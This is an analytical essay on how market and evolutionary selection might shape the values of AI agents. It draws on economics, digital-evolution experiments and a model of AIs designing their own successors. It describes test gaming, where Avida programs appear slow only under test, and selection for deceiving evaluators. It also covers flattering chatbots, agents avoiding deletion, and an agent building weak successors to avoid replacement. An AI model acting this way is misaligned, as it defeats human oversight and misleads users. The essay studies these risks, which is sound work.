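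*On the biological foundation of risk preferences* separates two kinds of shared risk. Environmental variations change the rates at which individuals are born and die, while natural disasters wipe out part of the population at once. Continuous rates add up over time, so a lineage that grows at 10% in good months and shrinks at 4% in equally common bad ones does as well as one that grows steadily at 3%. A disaster that kills half the population is harder to make up for, because the survivors have to double in number to recover.

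These results all concern risks to the number of copies, and attitudes to financial risk can differ. Suppose one server supports ten copies of an agent, but a second would support only four more because the agent would run out of customers. A coin toss between two servers and none gives seven copies on average, so the agent should prefer one server for certain, even if it is risk-neutral about copies.

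### Patience

Economists have studied a similar question about whose wealth lasts in a market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, analyzed traders who differ in their patience, beliefs and tastes. They measured patience by a discount factor, where 0.99 means that a trader values a given satisfaction next period at 99% of the same satisfaction now. They counted a trader as surviving if its spending doesn't dwindle to nothing, and found that survival depends only on traders' patience and beliefs, not on their tastes.

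The result requires complete markets, in which traders can insure against any event or bet on it. It also requires the economy's total resources to stay within some limit.

In *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley give a formula for a simple case in which the odds of each event are the same in every period. Each trader has a survival index:

s = log β − Σ p log(p / q)

Here β is the trader's discount factor, p is the true probability of an event, and q is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum runs over all possible events. It is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and increases as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes.

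Suppose two traders have correct beliefs and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98. Both have logarithmic utility, so an extra dollar of spending is worth half as much to them once their spending has doubled. The first trader therefore spends 1% of its wealth each period, and the second spends 2%. If their spending starts out equal, the first spends about 160 times as much as the second after 500 periods, since (0.99/0.98)^500 is about 160.

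Patience can also make up for mistaken beliefs. Suppose traders bet on a fair coin, and the patient trader wrongly thinks it lands heads 55% of the time. Its index is about −0.015, which is higher than the −0.020 of an impatient trader who knows the coin is fair. The patient trader therefore survives, and the better-informed one vanishes. If the patient trader thought the chance of heads was 60%, its index would be about −0.030, and it would vanish instead.

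"Tastes" has a narrow meaning here. The model has only one good, so traders' tastes differ only in how their satisfaction rises with spending, not in what they want to buy. The economist Armen Alchian argued more broadly in 1950, in a passage Blume and Easley quote in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), that the market selects businesses by the profits they actually make, whatever their motives. If so, an agent saving up to prove theorems would do as well as one saving up to heat the sea, provided they were equally patient and well informed. We can therefore predict more from market selection about how survivors would manage their money than about what they would want it for.

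Even the prediction about patience and beliefs can fail if resources grow too quickly. Suppose two agents earn 10% on their savings each period, and both have a discount factor of 0.99. The first has logarithmic utility, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to it once its spending has doubled. To the second, an extra dollar is then worth only a quarter as much. The second agent knows it will be much richer later, when extra money will matter little to it, so it saves less. Its spending grows by 4.4% per period, while the first agent's grows by 8.9%. After 100 periods, the first agent's spending has grown by a factor about 71 times as large as the second's, although the two are equally patient and well informed.

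Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) showed in *Market Selection* that markets eliminate poor forecasters if resources are bounded, or if there is a limit to how strongly traders dislike risking a given fraction of their wealth. They found that the result doesn't extend much further. Coury finds that when markets are incomplete, a range of beliefs can survive, including some that never approach the truth. Markets would be incomplete if, for example, an agent couldn't insure against being banned by its hosting company.

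*Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) studies traders whose dislike of risk is separate from their willingness to shift spending over time. Under many plausible assumptions, traders with less accurate beliefs survive alongside the others or come to dominate. For example, overoptimistic traders may invest more in risky assets, which pay more on average.

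### A race for unclaimed resources

In these markets, an agent keeps whatever it saves. Saving is less attractive when others can take what you leave. In an unregulated fishery, for example, a crew that spares young fish so they can breed may only be leaving them for rival crews.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out what selection would favor in such a race among the stars. His colonists land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" toward other oases. Nobody enforces property rights in an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive gets it. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate, that each colony can act on its own values, and that expansion has continued long enough for selection to determine what happens at the frontier.

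Under these assumptions, an average of only one seed launched from each oasis at the leading edge survives to settle a new oasis. If two typically survived, some colonies could launch their seeds sooner or send them farther, lose more of them on the way, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until colonies at the edge are using everything they can spare to go faster.

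The race also affects how colonists build their seeds. If the danger per mile of travel is constant, a trillion ordinary seeds do no better than a million that are twice as hardy, or a thousand that are four times as hardy. Hanson compares the whole process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

Selection at a frontier can favor patience about some investments and impatience about others. Once the wave of colonization has settled into a steady pattern, Hanson's colonists have infinite patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave, and discount only returns that fall behind. They would wait as long as necessary for a faster engine, but they wouldn't start a slow mining project that paid off after the wave had moved on. They also don't leave an oasis until growth there has started to slow. Colonists who get left behind hurry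 to catch up instead of building a stable civilization where they are.

Hanson says the same analysis might apply to more abstract frontiers, such as the possible designs that companies compete to explore. Software agents racing to occupy unprotected computers would be in a similar position. If somebody enforced ownership, however, an agent could keep a computer without using it immediately. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says the mix of personalities among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate. The prediction that frontier agents would spend resources quickly therefore applies only if nobody restrains the race.

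### Selfish, moral and visible preferences

Suppose agents meet in pairs, and each can give up 1 unit of resources to give the other 3. If they meet at random and only once, and can't see each other's values, helpful and selfish agents receive the same amount of help on average. Only the helpful ones give up resources, so selection favors the selfish ones.

Economists have studied this kind of selection more generally, using models in which preferences determine how agents act and the resulting payoffs determine how fast each type multiplies. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in 2007 that selfish preferences prevail when agents are matched at random and can't observe one another's preferences.

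Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences hidden but allowed agents to meet their own kind more often than chance would predict. They found that selection favors agents that behave as if they were maximizing

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

Here x is what the agent does, y is what its partner does, and π is the agent's material payoff. The first term is self-interest. The second is the payoff the agent would get if its partner also did x, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's demand that people act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. The degree of morality, κ, runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for a fully moral one. Selection favors a κ equal to the probability that a member of a very rare type meets another of its own type. This probability is 0 under random matching and 1/2 between siblings, and it plays much the same role as relatedness in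 Hamilton's rule.

Suppose two agents work on a shared project. Each hour of work is worth 1 to each of them, and working x hours costs an agent x². A selfish agent works for half an hour, an agent with a κ of 1/2 works for 45 minutes, and a fully moral agent works for an hour. Each agent gets a payoff of 0.75 if both are selfish and 1 if both are fully moral. AI agents that deal almost entirely with their own copies could therefore evolve to be nearly fully moral toward their partners, while agents that deal with strangers in an open market would evolve to be nearly selfish.

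Selection doesn't fully determine the survivors' motives. Alger and Weibull point out that if enough kinds of preferences are possible, some new type will always behave exactly like the existing one and do equally well. Their model leaves out agents that choose their partners or imitate another type.

Visible preferences change the result because other agents can react to them. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) showed that in almost every game, an agent can gain from caring about something other than its actual payoff.

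Suppose two agents sell reports that cost nothing to produce, and the price of a report is 12 minus the total number they sell. If both care only about profit, each sells four reports and makes a profit of 16. Now suppose one agent also values each sale at 3 on top of the money it brings in. If its rival can see this, the rival cuts back to three reports to keep the price from falling further, and the agent that values sales sells six.

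| Agent's values | Profit against a rival that wants only profit | Profit against a rival that likes sales |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only profit | 16 | 9 |
| Likes sales | 18 | 10 |

Agents that like sales make more profit against either kind of rival, so they take over, and everyone then makes 10 instead of 16. But if the agents couldn't see one another's values, a profit-seeker expecting an ordinary rival would keep selling four reports. The agent that likes sales would then sell 5.5 on average and make only 13.75, less than the 16 it would make if it cared only about profit, so selection would remove its liking for sales.

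Being visibly kind can also help an agent survive, if others help only agents they can see are kind. Being known to hold grudges or carry out threats can help too, because others may give way to an agent they know will follow through.

### Reciprocity and the "moral ladder"

Agents that meet repeatedly can reward help and punish selfishness even if their values are hidden. Suppose the pairs in the helping example have a 90% chance of meeting again after each meeting, and some agents are reciprocators, which help at first and then copy their partner's last action. Two reciprocators gain an average of 20 each in total. A selfish agent that meets a reciprocator gains 3 and then nothing, while the reciprocator loses 1.

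If agents are paired at random, reciprocators spread only if they make up more than about 5.6% of the population. Below that share, they lose too much to selfish partners before they meet one another. The random assignment of values could therefore have lasting effects, since a population that happened to start with 4% reciprocators might become selfish while one that started with 8% became cooperative. A patient selfish agent would also return favors if it expected favors in return, so cooperation doesn't prove that an agent values fairness for its own sake.

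The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall expects evolution to push machines toward self-interest once they help to design new technology, because a machine that promotes its own ideas will have an advantage. But he argues that a self-interested AI would do best by being slightly nicer than those around it. He bases this on tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs played repeated games against one another and the more successful ones became more common. Cooperative programs eventually emerged. Hall calls the pattern a moral ladder, because programs from a later, nicer population would be "eaten alive" in an earlier one.

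The "slightly nicer" prediction doesn't hold for every population. In the helping example, a few extra-kind agents would lose if they met strangers at random and only once. Hall's argument requires the nicer agents to find each other and to know whom they can trust. He suggests that an AI could prove its trustworthiness by publishing the source code of its utility function, the part of the program that ranks outcomes. Humans can't do anything quite like this, so AI agents might be able to cooperate where humans couldn't.

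However, a published utility function is useful only if others can check that the agent runs on it. A selfish agent that could publish a kind-looking one would get the benefits of trust while acting selfishly. *Recent Developments in Evolution*, a set of lecture notes, discusses such agents and concludes that once signals about preferences can evolve along with the preferences, "all bets are off". The outcome would then depend partly on whether values were easier to fake or to verify.

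### Would the survivors value knowledge?

Hall also claims that any rational machine will always value knowledge, because knowledge will help it with whatever goals it has. At most, this shows that the machine would value knowledge as a means to its goals, and would stop valuing it once further study stopped helping.

Selection gives the claim some support. In Blume and Easley's complete markets, a trader with correct beliefs outlasts an equally patient one with wrong beliefs. But this result applies only to beliefs about events that affect the traders' wealth, and knowledge of anything else gives them no advantage. Learning also takes resources. If each period's research raised an agent's growth by 0.5% but used up 1% of its resources, selection would favor less curious agents.

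Knowing a rival's values can even hurt an agent when the rival responds to that knowledge. In the example of the report sellers, a profit-seeking agent that can see its rival's liking for sales sells fewer reports and makes a profit of 9. If it couldn't see the rival's values, it would keep selling four reports and make 10, because the rival would have no reason to sell six if it knew the agent wouldn't cut back.

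Agents that plan badly are more likely to value knowledge for its own sake. For example, the worm-hunting birds in the experiment by Singh and colleagues planned badly, and they did best when they also liked novelty.

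## Why might the rest of their values be alien and hard to predict?

Two populations of AI agents could be equally patient and careful with risk and still want quite different things. For example, one might love tidy accounts and the other might love being asked questions. Their proxy values would depend on the environment they adapted to, which would be very different from the one that shaped human values.

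### How the environments differ

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that human empathy arose from our ancestors' need to predict what friends and rivals would do. Brains are complicated, but human brains are much alike, so our ancestors could imagine being another person and see what they would feel. Imagined feelings can cause real ones, which is why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. An AI can't start out predicting people this way, because it has no human body and doesn't work like a human brain. But copies of one model do work alike, so the same shortcut could give them something like empathy for one another that didn't extend to people.

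Selection could also stop favoring other human values. Yudkowsky and Soares describe romantic love as a distant echo of how humans mate, and an agent that multiplies by copying a file needs no mate. Human babies die without years of care, so parents who found them endearing raised more of them. A new copy can do everything the original could from its first second, so tenderness toward the young would be useless too. An agent without a body would also have no use for the pleasure people take in food, warmth and touch.

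Editable memory would weaken remorse. A person who has betrayed a friend can't choose to forget it, and the prospect of feeling bad for years is a reason to stay loyal. An agent that could delete the memory wouldn't have that reason, although its victim might keep a record. If two agents could also merge, combining what they had learned into a single, more productive successor, agents that insisted on remaining separate might fall behind.

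Speed would also affect what an agent valued. An agent that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person could do as much thinking while it waited one minute for a reply as a person does in nearly 17 hours. It might enjoy the company of other agents, but enjoying human company would waste its time unless people paid for it. It would also have little reason to value leisure, because it has no body that wears out without rest, and it would need customers to pay for its computing power even while it was idle.

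A value can persist after selection stops favoring it. Selection would make remorse rare only if it put agents at a disadvantage, as it might if it led them to turn down betrayals that would have benefited them.

### Four environments AIs might adapt to

AI agents could multiply in several ways, and each way would favor different proxies. The last column of the table is conjecture, since nobody has seen any of these values evolve.

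| Environment | What gets copied | Behavior that selection favors | Plausible proxy values (conjecture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to human users | The model or persona that people pay for | Pleasing customers and bringing them back | Liking praise, agreement or being needed |
| Selection by tests | The version with the best scores | Scoring well, with or without doing the task properly | Liking high scores, or liking whatever resembles a test |
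| Trade among AIs | Agents whose deals make money | Keeping useful bargains and detecting fraud | Liking balanced accounts, or disliking claims it can't check |
| Unsupervised replication | Any program that gets another machine to run it | Finding unguarded computers and avoiding deletion | Liking unused memory, or disliking virus scanners |

People would easily understand some of these values, since many humans like praise and a few like balanced accounts. A love of unused memory would be much stranger, but an agent that had it might be no harder to live with than a person with an unusual hobby, as long as it didn't try to clear the memory of other people's computers.

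A lineage could also pass through more than one of these environments. If developers first chose it by test scores and then sold it to the public, it might stay fond of tests even after this stopped helping it. Someone who knew only its current environment would have trouble explaining why.

### Surprises in digital evolution

Researchers were evolving computer programs long before today's AI systems existed. Their experiments show how badly people can misjudge what selection will favor, though they can't show which values would evolve, because the programs don't want anything. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 accounts from people who ran such experiments.

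Tierra, a simulated computer that Tom Ray built in 1990, is the collection's closest example of unsupervised replication. Its memory held programs that copied themselves. Ray made the copying unreliable so that mutations would keep appearing, and the system deleted the oldest programs or those that made the most errors. He expected to spend perhaps years adjusting it before anything interesting happened, but a complex ecology appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

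Programs in Tierra navigated their own code by matching patterns called templates, and a template could also match a pattern in a neighbor's code. Parasites evolved that had no copying code of their own and ran their neighbors' code instead. They were shorter, so copying them took less processor time. Some hosts became immune, and some parasites got around the immunity. Hyper-parasites then evolved that captured the parasites' processors and used them to copy themselves. Other programs cooperated by running parts of one another's code, until cheaters appeared that captured their processors as they passed from one program's code to another's.

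Some successful programs in Tierra lost the ability to copy themselves because they could use their neighbors' copying code. A reasonable guess beforehand would have been that programs would get better at copying themselves.

Another case is closer to selection by tests. Charles Ofria was studying how programs cope with high mutation rates in Avida, a similar world of self-copying programs, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He measured each mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and eliminated any that copied faster than their parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always presented the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs and to copy quickly outside the test.

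Ofria changed the test so that its inputs matched the normal environment. The programs then evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy faster afterward. Ofria finally solved the problem by following each lineage in the normal environment and removing any program that outpaced its ancestors there. None of the programs intended to deceive him. The test favored fast programs that appeared slow because it removed only those that appeared fast.

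Evolved programs have exploited badly designed tests in simpler ways too. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, once had to fix a program that sorted numbers. It made the program return an empty list, which the test didn't count as out of order. In another experiment, the test compared each program's output with the correct answers in a set of files. One program deleted the files, after which the test gave every program a perfect score.

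Competition among agents can also change what a signal means. In experiments with small robots that had to find food and avoid poison, some evolved to switch on a blue light near food and to approach blue lights. In some cases, competing robots then evolved to light up near poison. In other cases, the researchers expected competitors to keep their lights off, but some lit up at the food anyway and hid the light by driving behind it.

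We can't estimate from these stories how often selection surprises people, because the organizers asked for surprising cases and chose from 90 submissions. Many of the stories also involved a faulty scoring rule written by a researcher, and programs that simply multiply have no scoring rule. But Tierra had no scoring rule either, and it surprised Ray more than most.

### Several values can meet the same need

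One of Lehman and colleagues' cases shows how different rules can earn the same score. Researchers evolved simulated agents that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best agents had almost no internal connections and ignored most of what they could sense. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so an agent could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had last been right. Randomizing the order fixed the problem, because agents that merely alternated no longer scored as well as agents that recognized poison.

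Values can be interchangeable in the same way. If satisfied customers always leave high ratings, an agent could want either the satisfaction or the ratings. As in Mallen and Shlegeris's model, the outcome then depends partly on how easily each value arises. For example, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved robots that drove toward a light. Many of them got there by spinning, rather than by comparing the light on each side as the textbook design does. Far more of the possible settings produced spinning, and it also coped better with differences between robots. Nobody knows how many of the possible AI designs would produce each value.

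Yudkowsky and Soares think this undermines predictions that AIs will share human curiosity. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* describes a person who pokes at an odd patch of dirt just to see what is there, and finds buried treasure. Anyone who can think of this example already knows that looking into odd things is sometimes useful. An AI could know this too, and investigate without any delight in the unknown. An essay by Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences makes a similar argument about boredom. Minds that repeated themselves forever would fail, but this only makes variety instrumentally valuable and doesn't show that boredom is universal.

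They compare the mistake to expecting a robot arm to be soft and full of blood. A human arm needs blood, but a robot arm runs on electricity.

Kindness may be another trait that could have evolved differently. Yudkowsky and Soares think that friendship, romantic love and family love blurred together in humans into a general goodwill because our ancestors weren't yet clever enough to work out whom it benefited them to help. They imagine aliens who were better at mathematics when they began living in large groups. Such aliens might help a relative who shared 50% of their origins more than one who shared 12.5%, and otherwise form alliances only on explicit terms. AI agents that could compare code exactly might be more like those aliens than like us.

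Small uncertainties about each value also add up. Suppose a population has ten needs that proxies could meet, and a forecaster has an 80% chance of guessing the right proxy for each. On average she would get eight right, but her chance of getting all ten would be about 11%. The ones she got wrong might determine whether the survivors seemed alien.

### The effects of history

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. They live in a liquid with limited glucose and plenty of citrate, which this species can't normally use as food when oxygen is present. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that no population evolved the ability to eat citrate for more than 30,000 generations, although billions of mutations had occurred in each, and that one population had evolved it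 by generation 31,500.

The first *E. coli* that could eat citrate did so poorly. According to Blount's dissertation, the population didn't grow several-fold until shortly after generation 33,000. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the other eleven populations still hadn't evolved the ability 30 years into the experiment. Citrate had been there from the first day, so a biologist who watched for the first 14 years could reasonably have concluded that *E. coli* would never use it in these conditions.

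The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1989 that this kind of dependence on earlier events, which he called contingency, is central to the history of life. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains one way it can arise. Some mutations help only organisms that already have certain others, so the order of mutations matters. Blount and his colleagues tested this by restarting the citrate population from frozen samples of its ancestors. Bacteria from later generations evolved the ability again more readily than earlier ones, which suggests that at least one earlier mutation had made it easier to evolve.

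Lenski and his colleagues found something similar in Avida when they tested whether programs would evolve a difficult function that checks whether two numbers are equal. About half the populations succeeded, each in a different way, with solutions that took 17 to 43 instructions. Some of the successful lineages had gone through harmful mutations first, two of which cut fitness in half. A forecaster who assumed that every step would be an improvement would have ruled those routes out.

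Suppose two lineages of AI agents both depend on repeat customers. By chance, agents that like praise appear first in one lineage, and agents that like finishing tasks appear first in the other. Both kinds do equally well. Then the agents become able to contact customers unprompted. The first lineage starts asking for compliments and the second starts asking for work, so selection now acts on different behavior in each. The two lineages could end up with little in common, even though their circumstances were always the same.

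If AI agents exchanged memories, they could have a culture, and their values might depend on which messages happened to spread. Human values may have been shaped in a similar way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Christian belief in the equality of souls helped to end slavery, and that this belief may have spread partly because it obliged Christians to send out missionaries.

The bacteria took about 15 years to reach generation 31,500. A lineage of AI systems with a new generation every three months would take nearly 7,900 years. Programs that copied themselves every hour would take 3.6 years, so a rare accident could redirect their evolution within the careers of the people trying to predict it.

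### When new options appear

Selection can't distinguish between two things that always occur together. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the sweetener sucralose. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but selection gave them a liking for the taste of sugar. That made little difference until chemists made sucralose, which people like for its sweetness even though it contains no energy.

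Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AIs rewarded in training for winning human approval. Once such an AI had more control over its surroundings, it might drug people to make them express happiness. Or it might have some odder preference, best satisfied by something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

They also imagine aliens who know that humans evolved to want fat, sugar and salt. The aliens might predict that we would love bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and fail to foresee ice cream. *And it was surprisingly good* describes its writer trying the bear fat and liking it, so the aliens would have been right about human taste. But they couldn't have predicted from that taste alone which of many fatty, sweet and salty foods people would choose to make once they had freezers.

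In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson sums up the argument that even if you know how evolution or training produced a mind, you can predict little about what it will want in other circumstances. That may be too pessimistic if you can also study the mind itself. Somebody who lived among humans 100,000 years ago could have correctly predicted that their descendants would love their children, enjoy company and resent cheats, despite every invention since. It is much harder to predict values from the environment alone, before any of the agents exist, as we would have to do in this thought experiment.

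New options could appear often for AI agents, because the agents could create them. For example, the ancestors of the agent that hates having a low bank balance could avoid one only by earning money. If the agent learned to change the number on its own display, it could relieve its discomfort without earning anything, and its server would soon shut down. Selection would remove agents that did this and spare those that cared about the real balance. But that takes time, and before the display-changing agents were gone, another invention might mean that caring about the real balance no longer helped agents survive.

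### Reasons to expect familiar values

Evolution also repeats itself. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, by the paleontologist Simon Conway Morris, describes many cases of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrived at the same solution. Bacteria and archaea, two very old groups of single-celled organisms, independently evolved a rotating motor that drives a tail. Both groups also contain species that adapted separately to extreme heat or salt. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes a view that often accompanies such evidence, that if life started over, only the minor details would differ.

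Experiments in digital evolution support this view too. Ray had hoped for an alien tree of life, but his results included parasites, immunity and cheating, which biologists already knew from nature. Lehman and colleagues also describe simulated soft-bodied creatures that evolved opposing pairs of muscles, like human biceps and triceps, and stiff supports resembling bones.

Separate populations can evolve in similar ways even when their evolution also depends on their histories. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that bacteria short of food adapted in strikingly similar ways, but that many of their mutations were useful only after certain others. If AI values evolved like this, separate populations might share several broad values and differ in others because of their histories.

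The AI researcher Beren Millidge applies a similar argument to values. In a December 2025 talk (*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), he says human values came from Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until resources run short, and so are not an arbitrary list. He says the same process created all complex life. AI agents that competed for scarce resources would also face cheats, bullies and potential allies, so they might come to value fairness or loyalty.

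The best-documented evolutionary convergence is in organisms' abilities rather than in their values, and an agent can behave fairly without valuing fairness for its own sake. Cooperation among AIs also needn't include people. Agents benefit from cooperating with those who can help or hurt them, and humans might eventually be able to do little of either to much more capable agents.

The survivors' values might also be familiar if the competing agents started out as today's language models, whose values aren't random. These models learn from human writing, and Heylighen argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge. Selection would then act on human-like values from the beginning. An agent that depended on repeat customers might be more likely to end up with something like pride in its work than with a love of some pattern in network traffic, because people write a lot about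 pride. But people also write about revenge and fraud, and selection could make those more common if they helped agents survive.

It also isn't clear how far a model shares the human values it can describe. Heylighen says that current AIs have "acquired preferences" rather than inherent values, because their survival doesn't depend on them. Yudkowsky and Soares are more doubtful. They wouldn't be shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, but they think such universal kindness is still much more likely in an alien society than in an AI trained to solve artificial problems and predict human text. Their disagreement with Heylighen is over whether learning to predict what people write gives a system people's motives or only knowledge of them.

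Human customers could also keep AI agents' values familiar, as long as they decide which systems get copied. Heylighen agrees with Boudry and Friederich that selection by humans needn't produce selfish machines, and reasons that it makes AI submissive rather than domineering. An agent that cared about things people find repellent would have to hide those values or lose business.

But customers don't always choose what is good for them. Heylighen warns that chatbots that please their users can confirm unhealthy beliefs, and that some people have become psychotic or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged them. Suppose an honest assistant keeps 90% of its customers each month and a flattering one keeps 95%. If they start with equal numbers and gain no new customers, the flatterer will have about 3.7 times as many after two years. The wish to please is a familiar value, but selection by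 customers could make it far stronger in AIs than it usually is in people.

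## What changes when AIs design their own successors?

In the examples so far, new values have mostly arisen by accident, like biological mutations. Mutations occur whether or not they help, and most that affect fitness lower it. An AI that designs its own successor can aim for improvements. If one random change in 1,000 makes a program better, a lineage that changes at random has to try about 1,000 changes to find an improvement, while a designer whose ideas work half the time needs about two.

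AIs already do part of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although people remained central to AI development.

An agent's values affect its lineage through the successors it designs as well as through how it spends its money. An agent that wants theorems proved will look for a successor that proves more theorems, and that successor might multiply slowly. An agent that dislikes being replaced might deliberately build weak successors. In the Price equation, design belongs to the last term, which covers changes between parents and descendants. Depending on how good the designers are, design could raise fitness a lot in one generation or undo everything that selection had gained.

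### Evolution on a tree

Harris built his model of April 2026 for this situation. Each AI in it is a program that proposes successors. The design probability Q_nm is the chance that program m proposes program n, and it depends only on how program m works. People control the fitness function f, which is the amount of computing power they give to each program's successors. They can refuse to run what a program proposes, but they can't change what it proposes. The amount of program n in the next generation is

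y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

Here y_m(t) is the current amount of program m, and the sum runs over all possible parents. For example, if a program has a fitness of 3 and proposes one design 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, each unit of it leads to 1.8 units of the first design and 1.2 units of the second.

The programs form a tree that grows in only one direction. The number of programs that would fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a lineage will essentially never return to an earlier design. Biological mutations are roughly reversible by comparison, and a biological population can settle into a stable mix of types in which selection and mutation balance. A population on the tree cannot do this, because every generation consists of new programs.

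A program's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants. Harris measures it with the lineage exponent, which is the long-run growth per generation of everything descended from a program:

g_n = lim Z_n(s)^(1/s)

Z_n(s) is the size after s generations of a lineage that began with one unit of program n. The limit is the value it approaches as s grows without bound.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 1.5, but all its successors have a fitness of 1.0. Program B and all its successors have a fitness of 1.1. Starting from one unit each, A's line grows to 1.5 units in the first generation and stays there, while B's grows to only 1.1, so immediate results favor A. But B's line keeps growing by 10% each generation and overtakes A's in the fifth, when it reaches 1.61 units. After 50 generations, it is about 78 times as large as A's. B's lineage exponent is 1.1, and A's is only 1.0 because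 one good generation doesn't change an average over infinitely many.

A descendant's lineage exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. In one of Harris's examples, the original program has a fitness of 1, and every program is equally likely to propose a better successor or a worse one. The first step changes fitness by 0.5, the next by 0.25, and so on. The original program has a lineage exponent of 2, a fitness that its descendants approach but never reach. If its first successor drops to a fitness of 0.5, that successor has an exponent of 1, because its descendants can't exceed that fitness even if every later step is an improvement. In the long run, nearly the whole population descends from programs that improved at every early step. If successors inherit values along with designs, the values of a few early designers could spread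 through the population, even if those values didn't contribute to their success.

### When fitness rises

Without further assumptions, fitness in this model need not rise. If every program proposes a single successor that is 10% less fit, the population gets steadily worse because there are no better successors to select. A capable AI might still design worse successors because, as Harris notes, a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step toward a better design.

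He then considers two conditions. Under *η-preservation* (η is "eta"), every program has a probability of at least η of proposing a successor at least as fit as itself. Under *η-locking*, every program has a probability of at least η of proposing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies.

Locking is much stronger than η-preservation alone. Suppose η is 10% and a program has a fitness of 2. One unit of it produces two units of successors, of which at least 0.2 are locked copies. These double every generation, reaching 1.6 units by the fourth. With η-preservation alone, each generation might keep only a tenth of its successors at that fitness, so the guaranteed part shrinks from 0.2 units to 0.04, 0.008 and 0.0016 over the same period.

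Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit and η-locking holds, mean fitness converges to the highest value that programs in the tree attain or approach. Nearly the whole population ends up as close to that maximum as you like. If only η-preservation holds, the long-run geometric average of mean fitness is at least η times the maximum. If η is 10% and the maximum is 2, this lower bound is 0.2, which would allow the population to shrink by 80% per generation. Mean fitness can also keep rising and falling forever in this case. If fitness has no upper limit, unfit programs can repeatedly make up a large share of the population, even with η-locking.

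With bounded fitness, where selection works best, locked copies also take over the population. Self-design then almost stops, because most of the survivors reproduce without changing anything, including their values. The theorem doesn't determine what those values are, since programs with quite different values can have the same fitness.

### Selection for deception

The fittest programs may not be the most useful to people. Harris shows that if fitness is bounded, η-locking holds, and a program's expected usefulness is a bounded, continuous function of its fitness, then the population's average usefulness converges to the expected usefulness of programs with maximum fitness. But a good average would offer little reassurance if a single bad program could do unlimited harm.

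Harris also considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate them. Deception here can be any feature that makes a program look better than it is, whether or not it is intended. He assumes that successors inherit capability and deception independently. He proves that with bounded fitness and η-locking, both parts converge to their highest reachable values, because their sum can't reach its maximum unless both do.

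Selection can favor deception even when capability matters five times as much. Suppose capability can add up to 1.0 to a program's fitness and deception up to 0.2. A fully capable, honest program has a fitness of 1.0, while an equally capable program that also deceives its evaluators has 1.2. If both reproduce exactly and start in equal numbers, the deceivers outnumber the honest programs by about 9,100 to one after 50 generations.

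The result depends on deception being rewarded. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough that deception lowered fitness, selection would favor honesty by the same mathematics. Capability and deception may also be linked. A more capable AI might be a better deceiver, or planning the deception might use up computing power it needed for its work.

Harris suggests choosing which programs reproduce by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than by human judgment. He accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the task, but expects that they would no longer be selected specifically for deceiving human evaluators.

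Automated tests can also select for misleading behavior. Ofria's test in Avida involved no human judgment, but the programs still evolved to appear slow during it. Blind mutation was enough to produce those programs, and an AI that understood a test could design successors to pass it.

Objective tests also miss whatever is hard to measure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured Anthropic's progress with an index of easily checked tasks and warned that the index might exaggerate the real improvement. It is harder to check whether an AI is honest than whether its code runs. A lineage selected only by test scores could lose its honesty, by chance or because honesty slowed it down, without its scores falling. People still have to choose the tests, so an AI could benefit from influencing that choice.

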